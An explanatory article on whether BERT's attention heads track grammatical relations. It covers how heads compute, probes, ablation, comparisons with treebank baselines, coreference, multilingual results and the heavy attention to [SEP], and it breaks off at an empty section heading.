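# BERT's attention heads and the difficulty of interpreting networks trained on real text

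## What is an attention head, and what would it mean to interpret one?

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It takes in a passage of English and produces, for every word, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the passage or answer questions about it. BERT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models since. In a transformer, small components called attention heads move information between words, and the standard version of BERT has 144 of them. In 2019 several groups of researchers recorded which words each head links and reported that some of the links match grammatical relations. For example, one head tends to link an object to its verb, and another tends to link "the" to its noun. Nobody had programmed BERT to do this. It is harder to say whether these matches explain anything about how BERT works, and the answer depends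 on what an attention head computes.

### From text to vectors

Before a transformer can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries. A rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two tokens, "flight" and "##less", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. BERT's input also has a special token, [CLS], at the start and another, [SEP], at the end of each text segment, since BERT can take two passages at once.

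Each token then becomes a vector, an ordered list of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) builds the starting vector by adding three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for the segment it belongs to. In the standard model, each vector has 768 numbers.

A stack of layers revises these vectors step by step. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, the transformer, for machine translation. In each layer, the attention heads work in parallel and mix information across tokens. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the incoming vector, so a token keeps much of its earlier information.

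Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. If BERT uses the verb when it processes the object, one or more heads must have moved that information, either directly or through a third token. This is much of the appeal of studying heads. But a head in layer 8 works on vectors that seven layers have already mixed, so the vector at the position of "soup" also contains information from other tokens.

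### What a head computes

Three learned matrices turn each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j* in the input, *i* included. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides each score by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$, and then applies the softmax function, which makes all scores positive and scales them to sum to 1:

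$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The result, $\alpha_{ij}$, is the attention weight, the share of attention the head gives to token *j* when it updates token *i*. (The square root is there to help training, because Vaswani and colleagues suspected that long vectors produce large dot products, for which the softmax hardly responds to small changes.) Because the weights sum to 1, a head can't attend to nothing, and less weight on one token means more on the others.

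The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these shares:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

In the standard BERT the twelve heads of a layer divide the 768 numbers among them, so queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each and the divisor is 8. One more learned matrix, the output matrix, brings each head's result back to 768 numbers, and the layer adds up the twelve results. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the order of these steps makes no difference: one can send each value vector through the output matrix first and take the weighted sum afterwards. The output then reads

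$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$, the transformed vector, is what token *j* would contribute if it received the entire weight. Written like this, the contribution of each token is a product of two factors, and the attention weight is only one of them.

This example uses a toy head with invented values. Its input is "eat soup [SEP]", with [CLS] left out to keep it short. Each query and key has four numbers, so the divisor is 2, and each transformed vector has two numbers.

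| Token | Query | Key | Transformed vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eat | (0, 0, 0, 6) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| soup | (2, 2, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| [SEP] | (0, 0, 0, 6) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |

To update "soup", the head takes the dot product of (2, 2, 0, 2) with the three keys and gets 4, 0 and 2. Halving these gives 2, 0 and 1, whose exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67 for "eat", 0.09 for "soup" and 0.24 for [SEP]. The output is 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 2) + 0.24 × (0.1, 0.1), or roughly (2.7, 0.2). Repeating these steps for the other two tokens completes the table.

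| Token that the head updates | Weight on eat | Weight on soup | Weight on [SEP] | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eat | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.91 | (0.27, 0.18) |
| soup | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | (2.7, 0.2) |
| [SEP] | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.91 | (0.27, 0.18) |

The three columns of weights are the head's attention pattern on this input. The object "soup" puts most of its weight on its verb, while "eat", which isn't an object of anything, puts nearly all of its weight on [SEP]. "Eat" receives little from [SEP] because the transformed vector of [SEP] is short. For a 128-token input, the pattern has 16,384 entries. BERT produces 144 such patterns, or about 2.4 million weights for a couple of paragraphs.

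### BERT and its training data

Devlin and colleagues released BERT in two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger has 24 layers with 16 heads each and 340 million parameters. Nearly all the work on individual heads uses BERT-base. Researchers name a head by layer and number, so head 8-10 is the tenth head of the eighth layer.

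BERT was trained on two tasks. In masked-word prediction, 15% of the tokens were picked at random, and BERT had to predict the originals from the context on both sides. In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy", when "hairy" is picked, it is replaced by a mask token 80% of the time and by a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and is left unchanged the remaining 10%. BERT isn't told which visible words are genuine, so it has to keep a usable representation of every one. In next-sentence prediction, BERT received two passages and had to classify the second as either the true continuation of the first or a random passage. For example, "The man went to the store" is paired with a sentence about buying milk as a true continuation and with one about penguins as a random passage. Neither task uses labels for subjects, objects or any other grammatical category.

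Today's leading language models are far larger than BERT. They generate text by predicting the next token, so their heads can draw only on earlier tokens, whereas BERT's heads draw on tokens on both sides. Researchers have still studied syntax in BERT more often than in any other model.

Both tasks used text from English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words), and training made about 40 passes over it. This is a natural corpus, meaning that people wrote the text for their own purposes and no one has a full list of the regularities in it. A model can learn grammar from it, but also facts, clichés, formatting habits and anything else that helps predict a missing word.

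Artificial data comes from rules that the researcher wrote. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), for instance, trains attention models on sequences generated by a formula with a chosen number of hidden features. With two modified versions of the softmax, the researchers could remove heads one after another until about one per hidden feature remained, without a significant loss. They could make this comparison because they had set the number of features, whereas the corresponding number for Wikipedia is unknown, if it exists at all.

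### Comparing a head with grammar

Researchers do have a partial description of English from linguists. The BERT studies mostly use dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of labelled links between pairs of words, called dependency relations. In each pair, one word is the parent and the other depends on it. (Linguists call the parent the "head", which is easily confused with an attention head.) Universal Dependencies' *dobj*, a page from a project that annotates many languages on a common scheme, gives the example "She gave me a raise", where "raise" depends on "gave" as its direct object. Every word has exactly one parent, except for the root of the sentence, which is usually the main verb.

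A treebank is a collection of sentences with such annotation. Annotators draw the links by hand or correct a parser's output, and some treebanks are converted automatically from older annotation in a different format (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The best-known English treebank, the Penn Treebank, dates from 1989 to 1996 and, according to Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, holds about 3 million words with at least a skeletal parse, including articles from the Wall Street Journal. The Universal Dependencies collection is much larger, with 2.3 million sentences and 38 million words across all its languages (Zeman, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*, 2026), but that is only a little over 1% of the amount of text BERT trained on.

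Comparing a head with a treebank requires turning the head's weights into links between words. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used the simplest rule, which for each word predicts the other word that gets the largest weight. They ignored [CLS] and [SEP], and where BERT had split a word into pieces, they added up the weights going to the pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. On the toy head, the rule correctly picks "eat" for "soup". Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, used the same kind of rule and a second method, which builds the whole tree whose links have the greatest total weight.

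Researchers usually score a whole tree by its unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the percentage of words given the correct parent. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "Book me the flight through Houston", a hypothetical parser attaches five of the six words correctly, for a UAS of 5/6. It gives one of those five the wrong label, so its labelled score is 4/6. A looser variant, UUAS, ignores direction, so a link between "book" and "flight" counts even if the parser makes "book" the dependent. For a single relation, researchers report accuracy, such as the percentage of direct objects matched to the right verb.

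These figures mean little alone, because English word order is so regular. In the English treebank of Universal Dependencies, 96% of direct objects follow their verb, at an average distance of 2.2 words. A head that always attended two words back would find many verbs without any sensitivity to grammar. Heads are therefore compared with a positional baseline, a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance, chosen to suit the relation. On the Wall Street Journal text that Clark and colleagues used, the best such rule finds the verb for 40% of direct objects. For verb particles, like "up" in "give up", picking the preceding word is right 91.4% of the time, so a head with 90% accuracy on particles would do worse than the baseline. Over all relations, always choosing the next word as the parent yields a UAS of about 26.

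### Probes and ablation

The heads might also encode grammar jointly, without any single head showing it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal values while the model stays fixed. A typical probe takes a token's vector and predicts whether the word is a noun or a verb. Clark and colleagues built one that uses attention weights instead. For each pair of words, it takes the weights of all 144 heads in both directions, multiplies each by a learned number and adds up the results. The sum determines the probability that one word is the other's parent. They fitted the 288 learned numbers to a treebank.

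Unlike BERT, a probe is trained on the treebank, so good accuracy may reflect what the probe has learned as well as what BERT contains. As a control, Clark and colleagues trained a fuller version of their probe on a BERT with random weights in every layer above the word and position vectors. But even if a probe does much better on the trained BERT than on such a control, this shows only that the weights contain the information, not that BERT uses it.

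Ablation tests how much a model relies on a head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) multiplied each head's output by a switch that is either 1 or 0. With the switch at 0, the head contributes a vector of zeros and everything else runs as before. In the toy example, "soup" would receive (0, 0) instead of (2.7, 0.2). They then measured the change in accuracy of a BERT model further trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pruning goes further and removes the head permanently.

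### Three claims in one sentence

"This head tracks direct objects" is a natural way to report a finding, and it can assert at least three different things.

The description "tracks direct objects" may be a claim about a head's attention pattern, namely that the head puts the most weight on the verb when it updates a direct object. A treebank and a positional baseline are enough to test that claim. The description can still be too narrow, because the accuracy for direct objects is measured only on direct objects. A head that linked every noun to the nearest verb on its left would score well on them, even though the description would fit it poorly.

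The sentence may also mean that the head passes information about the verb to the object. The attention pattern alone is not enough evidence for this, however well it matches. Suppose that the transformed vector of "eat" in the toy head were (0, 0) instead of (4, 0). The attention weights would stay the same, with 0.67 still on the verb, but the output for "soup" would shrink from (2.7, 0.2) to about (0.02, 0.2), with nothing from "eat" in it. As Kobayashi and colleagues argued, one has to measure the transformed vectors too. Their lengths show how much each token contributes. Finding out what the contribution is about (the verb's identity, its tense, or only that there is a verb) takes a further test, such as a probe on the head's output.

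The most ambitious reading is that BERT needs the head for its predictions. Clark and colleagues did not claim this. They wrote that they wanted to find out what the model had learned, and that a head that has learned a syntactic relation is an important finding "even if that head is not always used" in a given task. A head can match a relation without being necessary for the model's predictions. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites earlier work finding that particular heads specialise in linguistic relations, and other work finding that researchers can prune many trained heads with little loss of accuracy.

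Testing whether the model needs a head requires ablation, which means removing the head and measuring the effect on accuracy. If accuracy holds up, the head is what Michel and colleagues call "redundant given the rest of the model", but it may still have carried the information if another head carries it too. If accuracy drops, the cause might be something else the head does. To tie the drop to direct objects, one would have to show that it is larger for predictions that depend on the link between verb and object than for other predictions.

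## What do the individual heads of BERT attend to?

Checking where a head's attention goes is easier than finding out what information the head passes on or whether BERT needs it. Clark and colleagues checked where attention goes for all 144 heads of BERT-base. They first looked for patterns unrelated to grammar, such as a constant preference for the neighbouring token, and then compared each head's attention with the grammatical relations marked in a treebank. Some heads match grammatical relations, but for many relations the best head is only slightly better than a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away.

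### Neighbours, special tokens and broad averages

To find general patterns, Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each made of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. They left all the words visible, whereas some are hidden during BERT's training. Most heads put little weight on the token they are updating. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, give on average more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five others, in layers 1, 2, 3 and 6, give on average more than half to the next one.

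Some heads, mainly in the lower layers, attend so broadly that no single word gets more than about 10% of the weight. Their output is roughly an average over the whole passage. Heads in the last layer also attend very broadly when they update [CLS]. The average entropy of their attention there, a measure of its spread, is 3.89 nats, the same as an even split over about 49 tokens. This fits BERT's training, because the answer in next-sentence prediction comes from the final [CLS] vector.

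Special tokens receive much of BERT's attention. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it goes to [SEP], although the two [SEP] tokens make up only about 1/64 of a typical segment. Clark and colleagues suspect that a head attends to [SEP] when its usual function does not apply. Heads in the lowest layers favour [CLS] instead, and those in the highest layers favour periods and commas. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports a similar shift from the opening to the closing special token in BERT-base and in XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of BERT.

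How many patterns does this leave that might reflect grammar? Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, tried to estimate the number. They took copies of BERT-base that had received further training on tasks such as recognising paraphrases, looked through the attention patterns and found five types:

- vertical stripes, where all tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, mostly [CLS] and [SEP]
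- diagonals, where each token attends to the previous or next one
- a mix of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where the input has two sentences and each token attends within its own sentence
- heterogeneous patterns, which vary with the input and have no simple shape.

Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 patterns by hand and trained an image classifier on them, which reached an F1 score of 0.86 (1 would be perfect). They then applied the classifier to up to 1,000 inputs from each task. The heterogeneous type's share of the patterns ranged from 32% on a paraphrase task to 61% on a duplicate-question task. They considered this type the most likely to contain linguistic information, so they treated its share as an upper bound on the proportion of patterns that do.

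It is not a strict bound, since a head can match a grammatical relation and still produce stripes. Head 8-10 links direct objects to their verbs but puts most of its attention on [SEP] when it updates words other than nouns. In a sentence with few objects, its pattern would be mostly one vertical stripe. The percentages are also shares of patterns rather than of heads, and each head produces one pattern per input.

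Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, grouped the 384 heads of BERT-large without using hand labels. They described each head by 21 measures of how much attention it gives to the current token, to special tokens and punctuation, and to words at various distances. An algorithm then sorted the heads into four groups. About a quarter of the heads attend broadly, and another quarter attend mostly to nearby words. A third mix broad attention with stripes in their attention maps, and 13% show mainly stripes. The groups resemble the types that Kovaleva and colleagues had picked out by eye. Three or five groups were also stable, but Guan and colleagues chose four because people could interpret them.

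### Heads that match a grammatical relation

To test for grammar, Clark and colleagues used the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank and took the word each head attended to most as its prediction. They scored every head in both directions, from dependent to parent and from parent to dependent, and reported the best result for each relation. In the table below, dependents are in italics and the baseline is the best positional one for each relation.

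| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct object | eat the *soup* | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 | 46.8 |
| Determiner | *the* soup | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 | 42.6 |
| Passive auxiliary | *was* eaten | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Object of a preposition | in the *bowl* | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 | 41.7 |
| Clausal complement | said he *left* | 8-1 | 48.8 | 12.4 | 36.4 |
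| Clause marker | *that* he left | 8-2 | 50.7 | 14.5 | 36.2 |
| Possessive | *her* soup | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 | 32.8 |
| Subject | *she* eats | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 | 13.0 |
| Auxiliary | *will* eat | 4-10 | 81.1 | 71.5 | 9.6 |
| Adverbial modifier | *often* eats | 7-6 | 48.8 | 40.2 | 8.6 |
| Verb particle | give *up* | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 | 7.7 |
| Adjectival modifier | *hot* soup | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 7.3 |
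| Preposition | eat *with* a spoon | 7-4 | 66.7 | 61.8 | 4.9 |
| Noun modifier | *tomato* soup | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 0.2 |
| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 8.2 |

The table includes passive auxiliaries, clausal complements, clause markers, possessives and particles because heads do well at them. It includes the other nine relations because they are common, so those nine give a fairer picture. The best head beats the baseline by more than 40 points on three of them (direct objects, determiners and objects of prepositions), by 13 points on subjects, and by less than 10 points on the remaining five. For noun modifiers, head 4-10 is no better than a rule that always picks the next word. Clark and colleagues wrote that BERT improves only slightly on the baseline for many relations, and that they would not say individual heads capture dependency structure as a whole.

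A small improvement over a high baseline can still be interesting. Guessing that a particle's verb is the word just before it fails in 8.6% of cases, such as "give it up", while head 6-7 fails in only 0.9%. The head must therefore find the right verb in about nine out of ten of the cases where the guess is wrong.

BERT's heads track subjects less well than the other central grammatical relations, and other evidence that they track subjects is also weak. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of early work on BERT, cites tests of subject–verb agreement in which BERT's attention weights were spread almost evenly instead of clearly linking the subject and verb.

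In nearly all the relations in the table, the dependent attends to its parent. The exception is the object of a preposition, where the preposition attends to the noun. Clark and colleagues suggest that the usual direction is easier for an attention head because a word has exactly one parent but may have several dependents.

One row depends on what counts as correct. In "the company's profits", the treebank treats "company" as the dependent of "profits", but head 7-6 links "profits" with the "'s". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct and took the disagreement as a sign that BERT had not copied a human scheme. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, went further and changed the annotation to suit the heads. For example, the original scheme makes "animal" the root of "cat is an animal", and they made "is" the root instead. Such changes are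 reasonable, since linguists disagree about these cases too, but they also raise the scores. When Limisiewicz and colleagues combined several heads to find subjects, accuracy was 76.0% with the changes and 70.1% without them.

### Could the best heads be lucky picks?

With 144 heads and two directions, there are 288 candidates for each relation, and Clark and colleagues chose the best one on the same sentences they used to report its accuracy. Some candidates will look good by chance. If all 288 had a true accuracy of 50% and made their errors independently, the best would score about 54 or 55% on 1,000 examples. So chance could easily produce a difference like the 0.2 points for noun modifiers, but not the 46.8 points for direct objects. Clark and colleagues also found that heads in the same layer tended to have similar attention weights on the same tokens, so the candidates aren't independent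 and there are fewer separate chances for a high score.

A stronger version of the objection is that any large collection of heads, trained or not, might include one that happens to fit a given relation. Htut and colleagues tested this with BERT-large, which has 384 heads, and RoBERTa, which has the same design but was trained longer on more text. For each relation, they picked the best head, ignoring the direction of the link, and then did the same for a BERT-large with random weights.

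| Relation | BERT-large (%) | RoBERTa (%) | Best fixed distance (%) | Random BERT-large (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 74.4 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjectival modifier | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverbial modifier | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |

The best of 384 random heads finds 12.9% of direct objects, while the best trained head finds 86.4%. Selecting the best head after testing them all therefore explains very little of the result. The random network is still a weak baseline, because it evidently lacks even a head that always attends two words back, which would do about as well on objects as the fixed-distance rule. The comparison shows that training produced the match between head and direct object, but neither baseline rules out a shortcut such as linking each noun to the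 nearest verb.

The remaining worry is that the heads were selected and scored on the same sentences. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this by choosing heads of BERT-base on 1,000 automatically parsed sentences from the European Parliament and scoring them on a different treebank. The chosen head still found 84.9% of objects, against 39.2% for the best fixed distance, and 95.2% of determiners, against 56.5%. For relations within a clause, choosing heads on just ten sentences was enough to beat the positional baseline on average. For relations between clauses, which are rarer and span longer distances, accuracy kept improving with more sentences but stayed low.

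Rare relations call for more caution. Htut and colleagues also examined a BERT-large trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its best head for clausal subjects, as in "*what she said* surprised him", scored 63.0%, compared with 48.1% before the extra training. But all their scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the treebank probably has only 27 examples of it. If so, the improvement amounts to four examples. For adverbial clauses the score rose from 26.6% to 34.5%, and for most of the common relations it fell slightly. Further training on judging whether sentences are grammatical changed little, which is perhaps surprising because that task is so close to syntax.

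### From single links to whole sentences

None of these heads can parse a sentence. The best one in BERT-base, 7-6, finds the right parent for 34.5% of all words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. The score is low partly because choosing the most-attended word may produce links that don't form a tree, so Htut and colleagues also applied their tree-building method to each head and supplied the correct root of the sentence. The trees were better than those from a random BERT but not much better than a simple chain in which every word attaches to its neighbour. Htut and colleagues concluded that BERT and RoBERTa have some "specialist" heads but no "generalist" head.

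Combining specialised heads works better. Limisiewicz and colleagues noticed that two heads often cover different cases of one relation. One head links an adjective to its noun when they are at most two words apart, and another does so at longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". So they averaged up to four heads for each relation and direction, then built a tree from all the averages. With 48 different heads, and again with the correct root supplied, 52.0% of the words got the right parent, against 35.5% for a chain of neighbours. With only one head for each relation and direction, the figure was 37.4%, so most of the gain came from using several heads for the same relation.

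Constituency grammar, an alternative to dependency links, divides a sentence into nested phrases, so that "the hot soup" is a noun phrase inside the verb phrase "ate the hot soup". Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, looked for such phrases in BERT-base. For each pair of neighbouring words, the method compares how a head distributes its attention when it updates each word. A large difference suggests a phrase boundary. The method splits the sentence at the largest difference, then splits each part in the same way until only single words remain.

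The best BERT head's trees had an F1 score of 39.47, and the best RoBERTa head's scored 39.60. A right-branching tree, which groups each word with everything after it, scored 39.46. The scores may be this close because Luo added a bonus that makes early splits more likely, since English phrases tend to branch to the right. If a head's differences were the same everywhere, the bonus alone would produce the right-branching tree.

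The heads look better on individual phrase types. The best head for noun phrases recovered 46.5% of them, against 24.9% for right-branching trees. For prepositional phrases, the figures were 57.3% and 42.4%. For verb phrases, the heads did slightly worse than the baseline, with 68.8% against 71.8%. But the noun phrase result is weaker evidence than the 86.8% for direct objects. A right-branching tree can't close a phrase before the end of the sentence, so it misses most noun phrases for a trivial reason. Luo also did not run the selection on a random BERT.

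### Coreference and semantic roles

Some links between words depend more on meaning than on grammar. In "Anna lost her keys because she was in a hurry", "Anna" and "she" refer to the same person, which linguists call coreference. Clark and colleagues took texts with annotated coreference, cut them to 128 tokens, and counted how often the main word of a later mention attends most to the main word of an earlier mention of the same thing.

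| Method | All mentions (%) | Pronouns (%) | Names (%) | Other nouns (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Head 5-4 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Rule-based system | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |

On coreference, head 5-4 comes within four percentage points of the rule-based system, which tries an exact match first, then the same main word, then agreement in number, gender and person. The head is relatively good at nouns that aren't names, perhaps because it can link synonyms, which the matching rules can't. The rules also choose only among phrases already marked as mentions, while the head's most-attended word can be any word in the text. A neural system built for the task reached 83%, but on full documents, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. The head's result is impressive for a model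 with no training on coreference, but it is a single score for the best of 144 heads, without the random-BERT control that exists for syntax.

There is less evidence that heads track semantic roles. FrameNet, a database of word meanings, labels who does what in a situation. For the verb "sell", the situation is a commercial transaction with a buyer, a seller and goods. Kovaleva and colleagues selected 473 short FrameNet sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, so that a head could not succeed by attending to the neighbouring word. For each head, they took the largest attention weight between the linked words in each sentence and averaged these weights. Two of the 144 heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", for instance, both gave a high weight to "he" when updating "agitated".

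Kovaleva and colleagues point out that both averages lie above the 99th percentile for all heads. But if the percentile refers to the 144 averages, the two highest will always lie above it. A useful comparison would have been the weights that the same two heads give to unrelated words at similar distances. In the example, "he" is also the grammatical subject, so the link could equally be syntactic. Kovaleva and colleagues call their finding limited evidence, which seems right.

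### All 144 heads together

If grammar is spread over many heads, a probe that combines all of them should do much better than any single head. The simplest probe of Clark and colleagues, which gives each head one fixed weight per direction, found the right parent for 61% of words in the treebank. But a head's usefulness depends on the word. Head 8-11, for example, is excellent for "the" and much less useful for a verb. A fuller version of the probe, in which each head's weight depends on the two words under consideration, reached 77%. It represents the words as GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers that capture which other words a word tends to appear near in a large collection of text. A word's vector is the same in every sentence. For "the" and "cat", such a probe could learn to rely mainly on head 8-11.

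| What the probe uses | Right parent (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (always the next word) | 26 |
| Attention of a random BERT, and word vectors | 30 |
| Word vectors and distance, without attention | 58 |
| Attention of BERT | 61 |
| Attention of BERT, and word vectors | 77 |

A probe learns from the treebank, so some of the 77% might come from the probe's training rather than from BERT. The random BERT, which kept BERT's trained word and position vectors but had random weights everywhere else, tests for this. The same probe, trained the same way, reached only 30% on it, so neither the probe's training nor the network's architecture can account for the result. However, the random BERT is an easy baseline to beat, because the fuller probe uses word vectors only to decide how much weight to give each head, and they can't help much if no head is informative.

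The probe without attention is a harder baseline to beat. It uses only the two words being compared and the distance between them, and it scores 58%. Adding attention raises the score by 19 points, but a probe that uses only attention scores just three points above 58%. BERT's attention therefore seems to contain a good deal of syntax that can't be recovered from a pair of words and their distance. It is unclear how much of this syntax a simple model could recover if it also used the surrounding words, because none of the controls includes them.

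Clark and colleagues also compared their 77% with the 80% scored by a probe that reads grammar from BERT's vectors. They inferred that the vectors contain little syntax beyond what is in the attention weights. This inference is shaky, as they partly acknowledge, because the vector probe uses only one layer and its score counts links in the wrong direction as correct.

### Other languages and other models

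English suits such tests because its word order is rigid. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested multilingual BERT, a version of BERT-base trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, on the same 1,000 sentences translated into 18 languages. They built trees from each head's attention, ignoring the direction of the links. The best head scored between 41% and 64%, depending on the language. Linking each word to its neighbours scored between 36% and 55%, and was always less accurate than the best head, though by only one point in French, Italian and Chinese.

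An English subject usually stands just before the verb, but in Hindi the object and its modifiers often come between them. Always picking the word at the best fixed distance from the verb therefore finds 39% of subjects in English and only 10% in Hindi. Head 3-9 of multilingual BERT finds 60% in English and 52% in Hindi, which it could not do if it relied on distance. The best head for finding objects varied much more from one language to another.

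Limisiewicz and colleagues studied nine languages with the same model and found a sharper divide. With up to four heads per relation, accuracy on relations within the clause was 73% for German, against 42% for the positional baseline. Results for French and Finnish were similarly good. The advantage was smaller for Turkish and Japanese, and in Korean the heads did worse than the baseline (32% against 42%). Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that the model had seen less text in these languages. Yet Korean had the highest tree score of all 18 languages in the study by Ravishankar and colleagues. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that Limisiewicz and colleagues chose their Korean heads on one treebank and scored them on another. Korean treebanks follow different annotation conventions, which is why Ravishankar and colleagues left Korean out of a separate experiment.

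Nearly all these results describe a handful of published models, each from a single training run, so they don't show whether such heads would appear again if training began from different random weights. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-base three times with different seeds and tracked its heads throughout. For each relation they took the best head, much as Clark and colleagues had done, and combined the results into one score. In all three runs the score rose sharply within a brief window, at the start of a steep improvement in masked-word prediction between 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The researchers saw similar curves in the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT reproductions by another group. The score was more stable afterwards with some seeds than with others, but specialised heads appeared every time.

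Heads that match grammatical relations don't appear if there is too little training text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained a small BERT with 32 heads on between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens, using five seeds for each amount. Models trained on the least text soon began to memorise it, and their heads did not come to match grammar. As the amount of text grew, the best head's score for matching grammar rose sharply over a fairly narrow range. The best heads for four common relations, including determiners and subjects, improved at about the same amount of text. The largest training set had about 7.7 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the original BERT's training data.

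The evidence for newer models is patchier. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) cites studies that found heads for specific syntactic relations in large language models and translation models. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) applies the most-attended-word rule to models like GPT-2. These models attend only to earlier words, so the rule has to count a link in either direction.

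Work on newer encoders, the models most like BERT, tends to address questions other than what each head attends to. *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) adds information about syntax to the position vectors of RoBERTa and of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT. The researchers then examined sentences that the modified model judged correctly and the original did not. In 85% of these cases, the modified ModernBERT gave more attention to the link from verb to object. But the researchers averaged attention over all the heads in several layers, so the result can't show whether ModernBERT has a direct-object head like BERT's 8-10.

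Much of the wider literature studies the same model and language. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. English is the only language in 69% of the papers. Among the 140 papers that look inside the models, 79% report clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, though Graichen and colleagues note that positive findings are easier to publish. They also found that 81% of the research only observes the models, without changing anything inside them to see what happens.

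## Does a large attention weight mean that a word matters?

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to [SEP], the token that marks the end of a text segment. [SEP] doesn't stand for a word, and every input contains it. If attention weights measured importance, [SEP] would be the most important token in almost any passage. Either [SEP] has a use that isn't obvious, or a token can get a large weight without mattering much.

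### Why heads might attend to [SEP]

When BERT's attention heads update [SEP], they give more than 90% of their attention to the two [SEP] tokens. This is evidence against one possibility that Clark and colleagues considered, that [SEP] collects information about its whole segment for other tokens to use. If it did, these heads should attend broadly over the segment.

Clark and colleagues' preferred explanation was that attention to [SEP] works as a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. The softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 for every token, including tokens to which the head's function doesn't apply. For example, the direct-object head, 8-10, mostly attends to [SEP] when it updates "quickly" or "of". [SEP] would suit this purpose because it is always present and is never hidden during training. The same pattern appears in a version of BERT that ignores capital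 letters, so it is probably not an accident of one training run.

To test the idea, Clark and colleagues computed a gradient for each attention weight, which measures how fast BERT's error in predicting masked words changes when that weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for [SEP] are very small, so a little more or less attention to [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions.

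The weight on [SEP] still has a large effect, because it keeps other information out. The gradient doesn't capture this effect because it describes a change in one weight while the others stay fixed, whereas in the real network more weight on [SEP] means less on everything else. In the toy head from the first section, "eat" puts 0.91 of its weight on [SEP], and its output is (0.27, 0.18). Without [SEP] in the input, the weight would split evenly between "eat" and "soup", and the output would be (2, 1).

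### Weight times length

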